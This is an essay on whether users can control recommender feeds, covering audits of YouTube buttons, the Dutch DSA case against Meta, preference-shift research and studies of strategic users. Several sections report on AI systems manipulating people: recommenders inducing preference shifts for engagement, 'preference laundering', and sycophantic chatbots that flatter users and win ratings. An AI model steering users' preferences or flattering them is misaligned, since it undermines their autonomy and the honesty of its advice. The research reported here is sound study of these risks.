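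The percentages are less exact than they look. Five puppets tested each method on each topic, so each measurement covered only 50 recommendations. On militant atheism, for example, "Not interested" reduced the number of unwanted videos from 21 to one.

None of the methods significantly changed the suggestions beside a playing video. Each puppet always opened the same video for this test, one on the unwanted topic, so many of the suggestions may have reflected that video and not the puppet's history. The groups were also too small to detect anything but large, consistent changes. The share of atheist videos beside the player fell from 28% to 6% after puppets watched neutral news, but even that drop was not significant.

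### Why real people got less from the same button

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, ranked the buttons quite differently. The researchers gave more than 20,000 volunteers a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every recommended video. Clicking it pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, chosen at random for each volunteer, or did nothing for a control group. The researchers then checked how often YouTube went on to recommend videos similar to the rejected ones.

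In Mozilla's study, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations compared with the control group, and deleting videos from the history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12%, and "Not interested", which was the most effective button in the puppet audit, prevented only 11%.

The studies measured different outcomes, but their results probably also differ because the volunteers and the puppets behaved differently. Liu and colleagues point out that Mozilla's volunteers could keep watching videos like the ones they had rejected, or also press YouTube's own buttons. A puppet rejected a single topic up to 40 times and watched nothing on it in between. The 88% shows what "Not interested" could do for a perfectly consistent person, while Mozilla's 11% is closer to what ordinary users could expect. The button may work least well for people who reject a kind of video and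 then watch another, because they give YouTube conflicting evidence.

Users ranked the buttons in almost the same order as Mozilla did, reversing only the two weakest, so they may have been judging their own experience quite accurately. Liu and colleagues concluded instead that users had misjudged the buttons, since users rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested".

Both studies are now more than four years old, and YouTube often changes its pages and its algorithm. Neither covers a control that accepts ordinary language. Researchers still use sock puppets. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) describes an audit of YouTube that used automated browsers in Kyrgyzstan set to prefer Kyrgyz. The browsers recorded recommendations on the homepage, in search results, in autoplay and beside videos. The audit examined which content YouTube prioritizes and did not test whether its buttons work.

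No one appears to have published an independent audit of Your Algorithm, Dear Algo or TikTok's topic controls. One would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give two groups of test accounts the same history, have one group ask for less gambling content, and compare the feeds while the request was active and again after it expired. For now, the main evidence on typed requests comes from companies' tests of their own products. Meta, for example, found that rejected topics returned less often on Reels.

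### Settings that do nothing

Asking users whether they feel in control would be cheaper than an audit, but their answers can mislead. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave people an experimental social media feed with control settings, some of which worked and some of which had random effects. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the control was fake.

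A feed control that does nothing can easily seem to work, like a placebo in medicine, because people expect it to and never see the feed they would have had otherwise. Someone who asks for more science and then notices three science posts can't tell whether there would have been three anyway.

The size of the effect is uncertain, since the later experiment with 762 people found a much smaller one. Even a small effect matters when the measured benefit is also small, or when a study compares a control with no control at all. The film fans who tried CTRL-Rec felt more in control with a text box, but some of that difference could come from having a box to type in. The drop in recommendations of films they had already watched is harder to explain this way.

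A study can separate the two effects by giving a third group a control that does nothing. Mozilla's control group and the buttons-only group in Meta's test of Shape Your Feed both had such a button. In the value-slider experiments, people instead had to pick out the feed that followed their settings. If they can't do that, a high rating for how much control they feel is weak evidence that the control works.

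A placebo control can do harm even if it makes people happier with their feed. Satisfied users have no reason to complain or leave, and those who blame themselves when the control fails won't report a fault. A company that judges its controls by satisfaction surveys could keep a broken one for years.

### What European law requires

In the European Union, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems. Platforms that offer several ways of ranking must also make the choice between them directly and easily accessible. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Article 25 prohibits "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people's choices.

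Bits of Freedom, a Dutch group that helped bring the April 2025 complaint, took Meta to court over these rules that September. Talks with the company had failed, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam found that Facebook and Instagram violated Articles 27 and 38, because the unprofiled feed was hard to find and turned off even when people only moved between sections of the app. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes this as the first legal decision of its kind. The court held that making users choose again each time "leads to choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

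The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice when they close the app and to make the option easy to reach. Meta said the work would take six to twelve months. It introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, but roughly 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

Meta appealed, but dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would contest that finding in full proceedings. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), decided on 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach that limit after 100 days of non-compliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million.

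Bits of Freedom lost on some design details. It argued that a small "v" beside "For You" did not make it clear enough that users could switch feeds, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the symbol a common sign for a drop-down menu. The court also left open whether Meta may remove functions from the unprofiled feed, because Bits of Freedom had complained about this but made no claim based on it. So a platform could obey the order and still make that feed unattractive.

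The result is not final, because Meta has gone to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Fabbri reports that Bits of Freedom announced this in May 2026. The order covers only the Netherlands, and Meta argues that European regulators, not national courts, should decide the matter. By the end of July 2026 the European Commission had not issued an official interpretation of the rule on accessible choices. In August 2025 it invited bids for research into how often people use such options, so it was still trying to find out whether a better-designed right would change what people do.

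Some rules outside Europe are similar. China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require services to let people turn off personalized recommendations and select or delete the tags used to target them. The control over tags resembles a legal right to a feature like Your Algorithm. New York passed a law in 2024 that restricts personalized feeds for minors by default. A parent can consent to these feeds, but the law gives minors no say over the ranking.

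### Switching profiling off leaves the objective in place

A right to a feed without profiling limits the data a platform may use. It does not determine what the feed maximizes. In the weighted sum from the start, a platform could replace its prediction for a particular viewer with the average for all viewers:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_k w_k \bar{f}_k(i)$$

Here $\bar{f}_k(i)$ is the share of all viewers who would take action *k* on post *i*. Everyone sees posts in the same order, but the weights $w_k$ haven't changed. If replies count ten times as much as likes, the post that provokes the most replies can still rank first. Someone who never argues about politics could see more political quarrels in this feed than in the profiled one, which took into account that they don't reply.

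TikTok announced a popularity ranking of this kind in 2023. Europeans who turned off personalization would see videos that were popular where they lived and around the world. A chronological feed abandons engagement as its objective, but Article 38 doesn't require the alternative to be chronological.

Article 27 comes closer to giving users a say over the objective. It requires platforms to disclose the main parameters, which resembles the first step in Kasy's proposal, and its rule on accessible choices could cover a choice between objectives. But that rule applies only to options a platform already has, so a user who wants replies to count for less, or stated wishes for more, can't demand a new setting. A right to set the objective would have to require platforms to offer such settings, and lawmakers would have to decide which weights people could change and how a court could check that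 the changes took effect.

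## Does control protect people from being steered?

A right to set the objective protects people from manipulation only if the system can't also influence what they ask for. A feed that maximizes engagement favors anything that keeps people watching, including videos they regret watching. If the feed instead optimizes for what people say they want, it doesn't promote unwanted videos just because they hold attention. Someone who asks for fewer gambling videos gets fewer, even if they would have watched them for a long time.

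This argument assumes that people form their wishes independently of the system. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes the opposite case, "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what people want toward its own ends, then appears to serve them by granting the new wishes. For example, a person shown celebrity gossip for a year may sincerely ask for more, and a system that provides it is following their instructions.

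Even a person whose wishes never change can have trouble getting an algorithm to follow them, and that problem is easier to analyze.

### Turning down a tempting item

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks what it takes to steer an algorithm that keeps maximizing engagement. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the viewer has two selves. A deliberate self decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive self decides for how long.

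In the main case there are two kinds of item. Item *a* is more tempting and holds everyone for longer, but some viewers get more out of item *b*. The model describes such a viewer with these quantities:

- *r(a)* and *r(b)* are the rewards, or what each item is worth to the viewer. Here *r(b)* is larger.
- *α(a)* and *α(b)* are the rates at which the viewer stops once they have started, so 1/*α* is the average time an item holds them.
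- *f(a)* is the probability that the deliberate self engages with *a* when the algorithm offers it.
- *γ* is the value of a reward one item later, as a fraction of its value now. The viewer's horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), is roughly the number of items they take into account.

The algorithm knows how common each type of viewer is and updates its guess about this one after every acceptance or refusal. It then recommends whatever should produce the most engagement in the long run. Offering *a* to this viewer yields an average of *f(a)*/*α(a)* in viewing time, and offering *b* yields 1/*α(b)*. To make *a* the worse choice, the viewer has to keep

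$$f(a) < \frac{\alpha(a)}{\alpha(b)}$$

If *a* holds the viewer for 20 minutes and *b* for 10, the ratio is 0.5, and the viewer must turn *a* down more than half the time.

Other people's behavior affects how much a viewer gives up this way. Suppose that everyone who prefers *b* refuses *a*, and everyone else watches whatever comes up. With the same viewing times, an algorithm that looks only one item ahead will open with *a* if more than half its users are in the second group. Each viewer who prefers *b* then has to refuse *a* to show what they want. One refusal is enough in the model, because people who prefer *a* never refuse it. If viewers who prefer *b* are common enough, the algorithm offers them *b* from the start.

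The refusal costs the viewer *r(a)* now, and every later item brings *r(b)* instead of *r(a)*. Steering therefore pays only if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}$$

With rewards of 10 for *b* and 8 for *a*, a viewer who refuses *a* gives up 8 immediately to gain 2 on each later item. Breaking even takes four later items, so refusing is worthwhile only for a viewer who looks more than five steps ahead, counting the refusal. A viewer who looks less far ahead accepts *a* every time and loses 2 per item for as long as they stay.

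The required horizon grows as the two items get closer in value. The required horizon is 10 steps if *a* is worth 9, and 1.25 steps if *a* is worth 2. The model therefore implies that people will readily reject content nearly worthless to them but put up with content almost as good as what they came for.

### What a disinterest button adds

Shirali then gives the viewer a button that signals disinterest. Pressing it has a small cost, *c*, such as the effort of an extra click, and the algorithm can see that the viewer has paid it. The condition becomes

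$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r(b)-\left(r(a)\frac{\alpha(a)}{\alpha(b)}-c\right)}{r(b)-r(a)}$$

The button lets the viewer send a clear message without giving up *a* entirely. Suppose pressing it reduces the viewer's reward by 1 and the ratio of the engagement rates, *α(a)*/*α(b)*, is 0.5. The viewer can press it and still accept *a* just under half the time, for an average reward of about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3. The immediate loss is 5 instead of 8, and the required horizon drops from 5 steps to 3.5.

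Even with no penalty for pressing the button, the required horizon would only fall to 3 steps, because the algorithm still maximizes engagement and the viewer still has to refuse *a* half the time. The button also helps least against the most compulsive content. If *a* holds the viewer ten times as long as *b*, the viewer can accept it less than a tenth of the time. That is worth at most 0.8, which is less than the penalty for pressing the button, so the viewer might as well always refuse *a*, and the required horizon returns to 5 steps.

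In the model, pressing the button doesn't discourage the algorithm if the viewer keeps accepting *a* too often. This could help explain why YouTube's "Not interested" button worked much better for scripted puppet accounts than for Mozilla's volunteers.

These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that viewers know what each item is worth to them and commit to a strategy, and that the algorithm already has the strategy of every type of viewer. The algorithm assesses them using only whether they engage and press the button, not how long they stay. The results also assume that viewers' interests stay fixed for the whole session and that content creators don't adapt. Finally, they assume that the deliberate self fully controls the decision to engage, which is doubtful for someone who opens an app without thinking.

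Shirali did not test the model on people. The rewards in the example are invented, and we can't learn from the model how many items ahead people actually plan. To send a signal, viewers would also have to refuse things they would enjoy, and such signals can mislead a system too.

### Measuring a shift in preferences

Viewers' tastes never change in Shirali's model, but real people's tastes do, partly because of what they see. A change caused by a system's choices is called an induced preference shift. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that a recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement has an incentive to cause such shifts. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because there is more content for them, so the recommender can raise engagement by shifting people toward those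 tastes, even if nobody at the company intends it.

A system that maximizes stated satisfaction instead of engagement still has an incentive to steer people. If it learns to maximize how satisfied people will say they are over the next year, it can give them what they ask for or get them to ask for something easier to provide. The incentive is much weaker in a system that only matches today's feed to today's request, because next month's requests don't affect its score. But a platform can weaken that protection by also using the request as an input to its main ranking model, as Meta does.

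Carroll and colleagues propose estimating these shifts before a company releases a new recommender:

1. Train a model on records of what people saw and what they chose. The model estimates each person's current preferences and predicts their next choice.
2. Simulate the same people using the new recommender, and add each simulated choice to their history before predicting the next one.
3. Compare the resulting preferences with a "safe" path. One such path keeps the person's initial preferences. Another uses the preferences they would develop if they received random recommendations, which the researchers call natural shifts.
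4. Train the recommender with a penalty for moving people away from the safe paths.

They measure the distance from a safe path as

$$D = \sum_t \left(x_t\cdot u_t - x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right)$$

where $x_t$ describes the item chosen at step *t*, $u_t$ is the person's preferences under the new recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is their preferences on the safe path. Each product gives the value of the item according to one set of preferences. A large *D* means that people like what they get mainly because their tastes have changed.

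The researchers tested the method on simulated users. This table shows the total value of the chosen items, judged by three sets of preferences:

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans over many steps, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans over many steps, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

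The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users ended up with items worth slightly less than nothing by their original standards. The penalty prevented most of this. It also cut engagement by 30%, which the paper calls a slight loss. Engagement was still only 8% lower than with the recommender that looked one step ahead. Results were similar when the researchers trained the penalized system on a model learned from users' choices, without access to their true preferences.

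The experiment can't show how much real feeds change people. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that it rewarded manipulation, by making users with certain tastes more predictable. They needed simulated users because they had to check their estimates against true preferences, which nobody can look up for a real person. Random recommendations are also a questionable baseline, since random posts influence people too.

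The last row of the table shows a different problem. The penalized system's choices were worth more under users' initial preferences (6.21) than under their current ones (5.28), so it partly served outdated preferences.

### Which preferences should count?

If a system can change the preferences people use to judge it, someone has to decide whether to go by their judgment from before the change or after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to override one of her two requests. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction could instead learn to soothe her worries about her health, which would leave her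 truly satisfied but would have horrified her at the start.

The usual mathematical model of an AI system gives each action a fixed reward. Carroll and colleagues make the reward depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores 100. If the system adds up these scores as they occur, the total becomes positive when it shows him the third.

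No policy is best by both sets of Bob's preferences, and we can't tell from the numbers which set is right. The same numbers could describe a system that gets Bob to try exercise, which he hates at first and later loves. Many people would object to the first system but welcome this one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a problem with each:

| Preferences that count | Attraction | Problem |
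|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The person living through the moment judges it | The system gains by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Those at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Those at the start | The system seems to have no reason to change them | It may hold people to wishes they would have outgrown |
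| Those they would have had without the system | People can change naturally | The system can't help them do better than that |
| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | It rules out manipulation | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
| Those at the next step only | The system can't plan to change people | Clickbait still pays |
| One set chosen as correct | It can reflect a person's considered wishes | Someone has to choose it |
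| Every set the person could come to have | No version of the person is worse off | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A system that serves a person's initial preferences can still change what they want and leave them unhappy, even if they record those preferences before the system has had any influence. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so his assistant keeps encouraging him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates it, but the assistant goes on encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition.

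Asking people again from time to time doesn't necessarily solve this. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system asks, he will request more conspiracy theories, both then and the next time. This is the most serious objection to relying on control as protection, because even a person's up-to-date instructions can be a product of the system's influence.

Judging by people's later preferences has the opposite weakness. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual way of training chatbots, in which human raters judge finished answers. An answer can earn a high rating by being good, but also by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

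Reflective preferences are one example of a set chosen as correct. They seem to avoid both problems because they depend on what a person would want after careful thought, not on when the system asks. But somebody has to decide how much thought is enough and which influences are legitimate. The interviews about Bluesky feeds showed that even helping people reflect may change their standards. As with Derek, serving the chosen preferences can also lead a person away from them.

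*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting influence without trying to eliminate it. The system gets a budget for how far it may move a person's preferences in total, compared with a baseline, and a maximum for each step. For an educational system, the baseline might be the influence of a human tutor. A person could in principle set the budget to reflect how much they are willing to be changed. Someone would still have to choose the baseline and decide how to measure the distance from it.

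The examples of Bob and Derek show that each standard can fail, but not that it often does. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which wishes count when a person changes. The practical question is how much real systems change people, and whether taking back control reverses those changes.

### Switching the algorithm off

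The simplest way to take back control of a feed is to switch it to chronological order. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the political effects of this switch on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in the same three-month experiment that reduced the time people spent there. The chronological feed showed people more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, it also showed them less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

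The study found no significant effect on participants' polarization over issues, hostility between parties, political knowledge or other key attitudes. The algorithms may have had little influence on these attitudes, or they may already have had an effect that three months without them did not reverse.

A later experiment on X also tested the effect of switching the algorithm on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could compare people who switched in either direction with similar people who kept their original feed.

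Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction:

| Among people who began on the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities that matched Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% |

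On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility between parties did not change significantly. Among people who began on the algorithmic feed, switching it off did not significantly change any of these views.

Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation that matters for any control based on people's past choices. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservatives and political activists and fewer from news organizations, and some users then followed the accounts it had shown them. Among users who had switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who later switch the algorithm off still follow those accounts, so its influence can continue in the chronological feed.

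The researchers tested this by examining participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study, whether or not they were using them. Among those who had started on the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed by 9 percentage points. This estimate comes only from participants who ran a browser extension, so it is less certain than the main results. But it shows how a stated preference can reflect the algorithm's influence. Following an account is a deliberate choice, and by far the most widely used feed control, but the algorithm helps determine which accounts people come across.

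The experiment doesn't prove that the effect is irreversible, because no group switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, so they may have reacted differently from everyone else. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics did not remove the difference between the two groups, but the groups could also differ in something unmeasured, such as a desire for control. The results are specific to X in 2023. A change of opinion isn't evidence of manipulation on its own, since good arguments can also change people's opinions.

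Changing what an algorithm promotes may do more than switching it off. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports on an experiment with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. Researchers re-ranked the users' feeds according to whether posts expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and this changed how participants felt about their political opponents. Because the researchers chose the new ranking, the experiment doesn't show that people would choose it themselves.

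### People often prefer chatbots that agree with them

A chatbot can influence people's wishes and receive their ratings in the same conversation. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts about personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

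The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives, and the chatbot either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. Those who got the sycophantic version felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were 13% more willing to use it again. If users set a chatbot's objective through their ratings, they could therefore make it more sycophantic.

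A setting for less flattery would help only people who recognize flattery. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In another of the experiments, the researchers told some people the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the AI less, but the advice influenced them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, so some participants may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) adds an ordinary chatbot to the comparison. People were less satisfied with a deliberately objective version than with the ordinary one or either of two sycophantic ones. But their ratings of satisfaction, trust and respect did not differ significantly between the ordinary chatbot and the sycophantic ones, and extra flattery did not make conversations longer.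 People may just dislike bluntness, although an ordinary chatbot may already be somewhat sycophantic.

When people can compare chatbots directly, many choose the flattering one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A single default based on the majority's taste would give the other 45.4% more flattery than they want, and individual controls could help them.

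Comments about ChatGPT are similarly divided. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users no longer trusted the chatbot's judgment because it would validate any position, while others valued the validation and felt it had improved their mental health. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day might choose a warm answer even on reflection.

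*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that a chatbot might weaken people's judgment or control over their actions. The risk was higher when users relied heavily on the chatbot. In conversations with this risk, signs of actual harm to users' autonomy were most strongly associated with emotional attachment to the chatbot and with treating it as an authority. These are correlations, and people who already have trouble making decisions may be more likely to become dependent.

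Letting people decide in advance how a chatbot should treat them might protect them. Someone could ask it, while calm, to challenge them whenever they describe an argument with their partner. During the next argument they might tell it to stop, which would put the chatbot in the same position as Alice's assistant. Cheng and colleagues did not test advance instructions. They recommend auditing chatbots before release and training them toward objectives based on long-term outcomes, because they doubt that companies will reduce sycophancy while users reward it. These measures could protect people who can't recognize flattery, but an auditor or a company, rather than the user, would then decide which of the user's preferences should count.

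## Can the controls themselves be gamed?

If a platform acts on what people click and ask for, they have a reason to choose their clicks and requests for the effect on later recommendations. People who do this, called strategic users, are usually trying to get a better feed. Creators, advertisers and organized groups of accounts have a different reason to game the same controls, because they gain when a system mistakes their posts for what people asked for. A creator might mislabel a post to get it into feeds where it doesn't belong.

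### Ten minutes with a music player

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people behave differently when they know how a recommender learns. The researchers built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways.

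Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. At the start, the researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical taste of the general population. Before the second session, one group learned that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another learned that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third group got no information. Everyone heard songs drawn at random from the same collection, so differences in the recommendations can't explain differences in behavior.

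People who were told about likes and dislikes used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who were told about listening time. The first figure is about 1.8 times the second, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. The listening-time group also rated three fewer songs than the group given no information. Nobody had mentioned likes to them, but they apparently worked out that likes would now count for less. Listening times varied slightly more in this group, but the difference was not significant.

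The promise of recommendations also changed people's behavior. Those who expected them rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some listening to train the recommender. The promise added 4.7 ratings among frequent users of music services and 1.5 among the rest.

One result fits this explanation less well. Information about likes should have mattered most to people who expected recommendations, but it mattered about equally to those who didn't. People could have been acting out of habit from services like Spotify, or trying to follow the researchers' hints. The experiment was also short, and the researchers told people how the algorithm learns, which most platforms don't do.

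In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described using such tactics on platforms they use. This figure is uncertain because the question suggested examples of tactics, and ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten separate runs whose results varied widely. The answers themselves are more informative. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but clicked "like" on it to get more punk. Others keep several YouTube accounts, or don't "like" a song if it's the only one they enjoy by that artist.

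### Why exaggeration pays

People gain most from exaggerating their tastes when a platform would otherwise mistake them for someone more typical. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a platform that shows each new viewer a mixed sample of content, records what they watch, and then chooses one kind of content to show them.

In a simplified version of their main example, most users like football and pop hits, and a minority like chess and pop hits. Chess fans enjoy nine out of ten hits and nine out of ten chess videos, but no football. The platform gives a chess feed to anyone who has watched a chess video, and a football feed to anyone who has watched hits but no chess. A viewer scores 1 for each video they enjoy, −1 for each they sit through without enjoying, and 0 for each they skip. The final feed has ten videos.

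Suppose a chess fan's sample contains a good hit and a dull chess video. If they watch only the hit, they gain 1 and then skip the ten football videos that follow, so their total is 1. If they also watch the chess video, they gain nothing overall from the sample but 9 from the chess feed that follows. If the sample contains no chess, they do better to skip everything, including the hit. Other chess fans also avoid hits, so the platform has learned to treat an empty record as the sign of a chess fan, and their total is again 9 instead of 1.

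The chess fans behave more like stereotypical chess fans than they naturally would, which hurts their own group. Haupt and colleagues prove that, when there are two groups, each member would be at least as well off if the others in their group behaved naturally. If most chess fans watch every chess video, the platform concludes that real fans never skip one and has more trouble recognizing those who do. Despite their effort, the chess fans in this example get nine good videos out of ten, the same as they would if the platform showed everyone a feed of hits. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyzes how members of a minority could instead coordinate their behavior.

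Explicit controls remove part of the problem, because a chess fan who can type "more chess" doesn't have to sit through a dull video to signal that interest. Haupt and colleagues therefore think platforms can take such feedback at face value more safely than viewing records. But if the algorithm gives a control little weight, users have a new reason to exaggerate.

Suppose someone wants slightly less celebrity gossip and slightly more local news. A gossip post has a predicted engagement of 0.8 and a news post 0.5. An honest request gives them fit scores of −0.2 and 0.3. At a control weight of 0.3 in Meta's formula, the gossip post still ranks higher, by 0.50 to 0.44. If the person claims to hate gossip and want only local news, the fit scores become −1 and 1, and the news post ranks higher, by 0.65 to 0.26. At a control weight of 0.6, the news post would have ranked higher with the honest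 request, by 0.38 to 0.20. A platform that gives requests little weight can therefore receive exaggerated ones and wrongly conclude that people don't know what they want.

### How tactics mislead a platform

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) examines how strategic users affect the platform's knowledge. Its main example is a film service that recognizes three types of viewer: those who like only horror, only comedy, or both equally. Suppose a viewer enjoys eight of the service's ten horror films and two of its ten comedies. If they click on everything they enjoy, the service classifies them as liking both genres equally and recommends equal amounts of each, so they enjoy half of what they see. If they ignore the comedies, the service recommends only horror, and they enjoy 80% of what they see. The service earns money from clicks, so it gains too.

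These tactics become a problem when the service changes its algorithm. Because its records show a viewer who never clicks on comedies, the service expects to lose engagement if it demotes violent films. But the viewer might then start clicking on the comedies they had been ignoring. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can expect a change to reduce engagement when it would actually increase it. An A/B test avoids this mistake only if it runs long enough for people to notice the change and adjust their tactics.

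A more detailed model of users can also make things worse. The horror fan's tactic relies on the service mistakenly concluding that they like only horror. Suppose the service adds a fourth user type that matches the fan's clicks more closely but comes with recommendations they like less. The old tactic now produces a worse feed, so the fan has to find another. If the new tactic involves fewer clicks, the service earns less than it did with the cruder model. The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. The same theory assumes that a more detailed model does no harm when people simply click on what they like.

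Cen and colleagues suggest designing algorithms so that users have no reason to game them. They call an algorithm trustworthy if users gain nothing by acting strategically and also get at least a minimum benefit. The second condition matters because a service that offered only films everybody hates would also meet the first. One of their recommendations is to offer several algorithms, so that someone who wants junk on some evenings and serious programs on others could switch between them instead of keeping two accounts.

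### Misreporting to one's own agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that a person can have a reason to mislead the software agent acting for them when several agents compete. In one example, two firms make the same product, and each tells its agent what a unit costs to make. The agents then repeatedly choose how much to produce and learn from the results. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and the true unit cost is 0.5 for both firms.

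| Costs reported to the agents | Quantity, firm A | Quantity, firm B | Price | Profit, firm A | Profit, firm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| A reports 0.375, B reports 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Both report 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

When firm A understates its cost, its agent produces more than its true cost justifies. Firm B's agent responds to the lower price by producing less, and firm A gains more from that cut than it loses by overproducing. But firm B has the same incentive. When both firms understate their costs as far as is profitable, they earn less than if both had been honest.

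In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, misreporting leaves both sides better off. They also report a companion paper's finding about second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves in these auctions do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, but people who use learning agents to bid can gain by giving the agents false values. A rule that is strategyproof for people, meaning that no one gains by misreporting, may therefore stop being so when agents act for them.

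This problem matters less for feeds, where one person's request hardly affects what others see, than for systems that distribute something scarce, such as advertising space or rides. Hiring and lending raise another issue. Cen and colleagues point out that strategic viewers generally want a recommender to infer their preferences correctly, whereas a loan applicant may want approval even if refusal would be correct. Lenders therefore have more reason than feed operators to distrust what people say about themselves.

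### Are strategic users rare?

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz expect little strategic behavior from users. They think people will mostly choose whichever available option they like best, because the whole system is too complicated to reason about. They also predict that two-way controls, which let people state their preferences and get explanations, will increase trust and give people less reason to manipulate the system.

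The disagreement is partly about what "strategic" means. Boutilier and colleagues call an action strategic only if the person taking it anticipates how others will act or react. Suppose someone picks a song they don't much like so that the service will suggest better ones by the same artist. If they believe the service is trying to help, this counts as planning, not strategy. Most of the behavior in the music experiment would also count as planning, as would turning down a tempting item in Shirali's model of viewers who look several items ahead.

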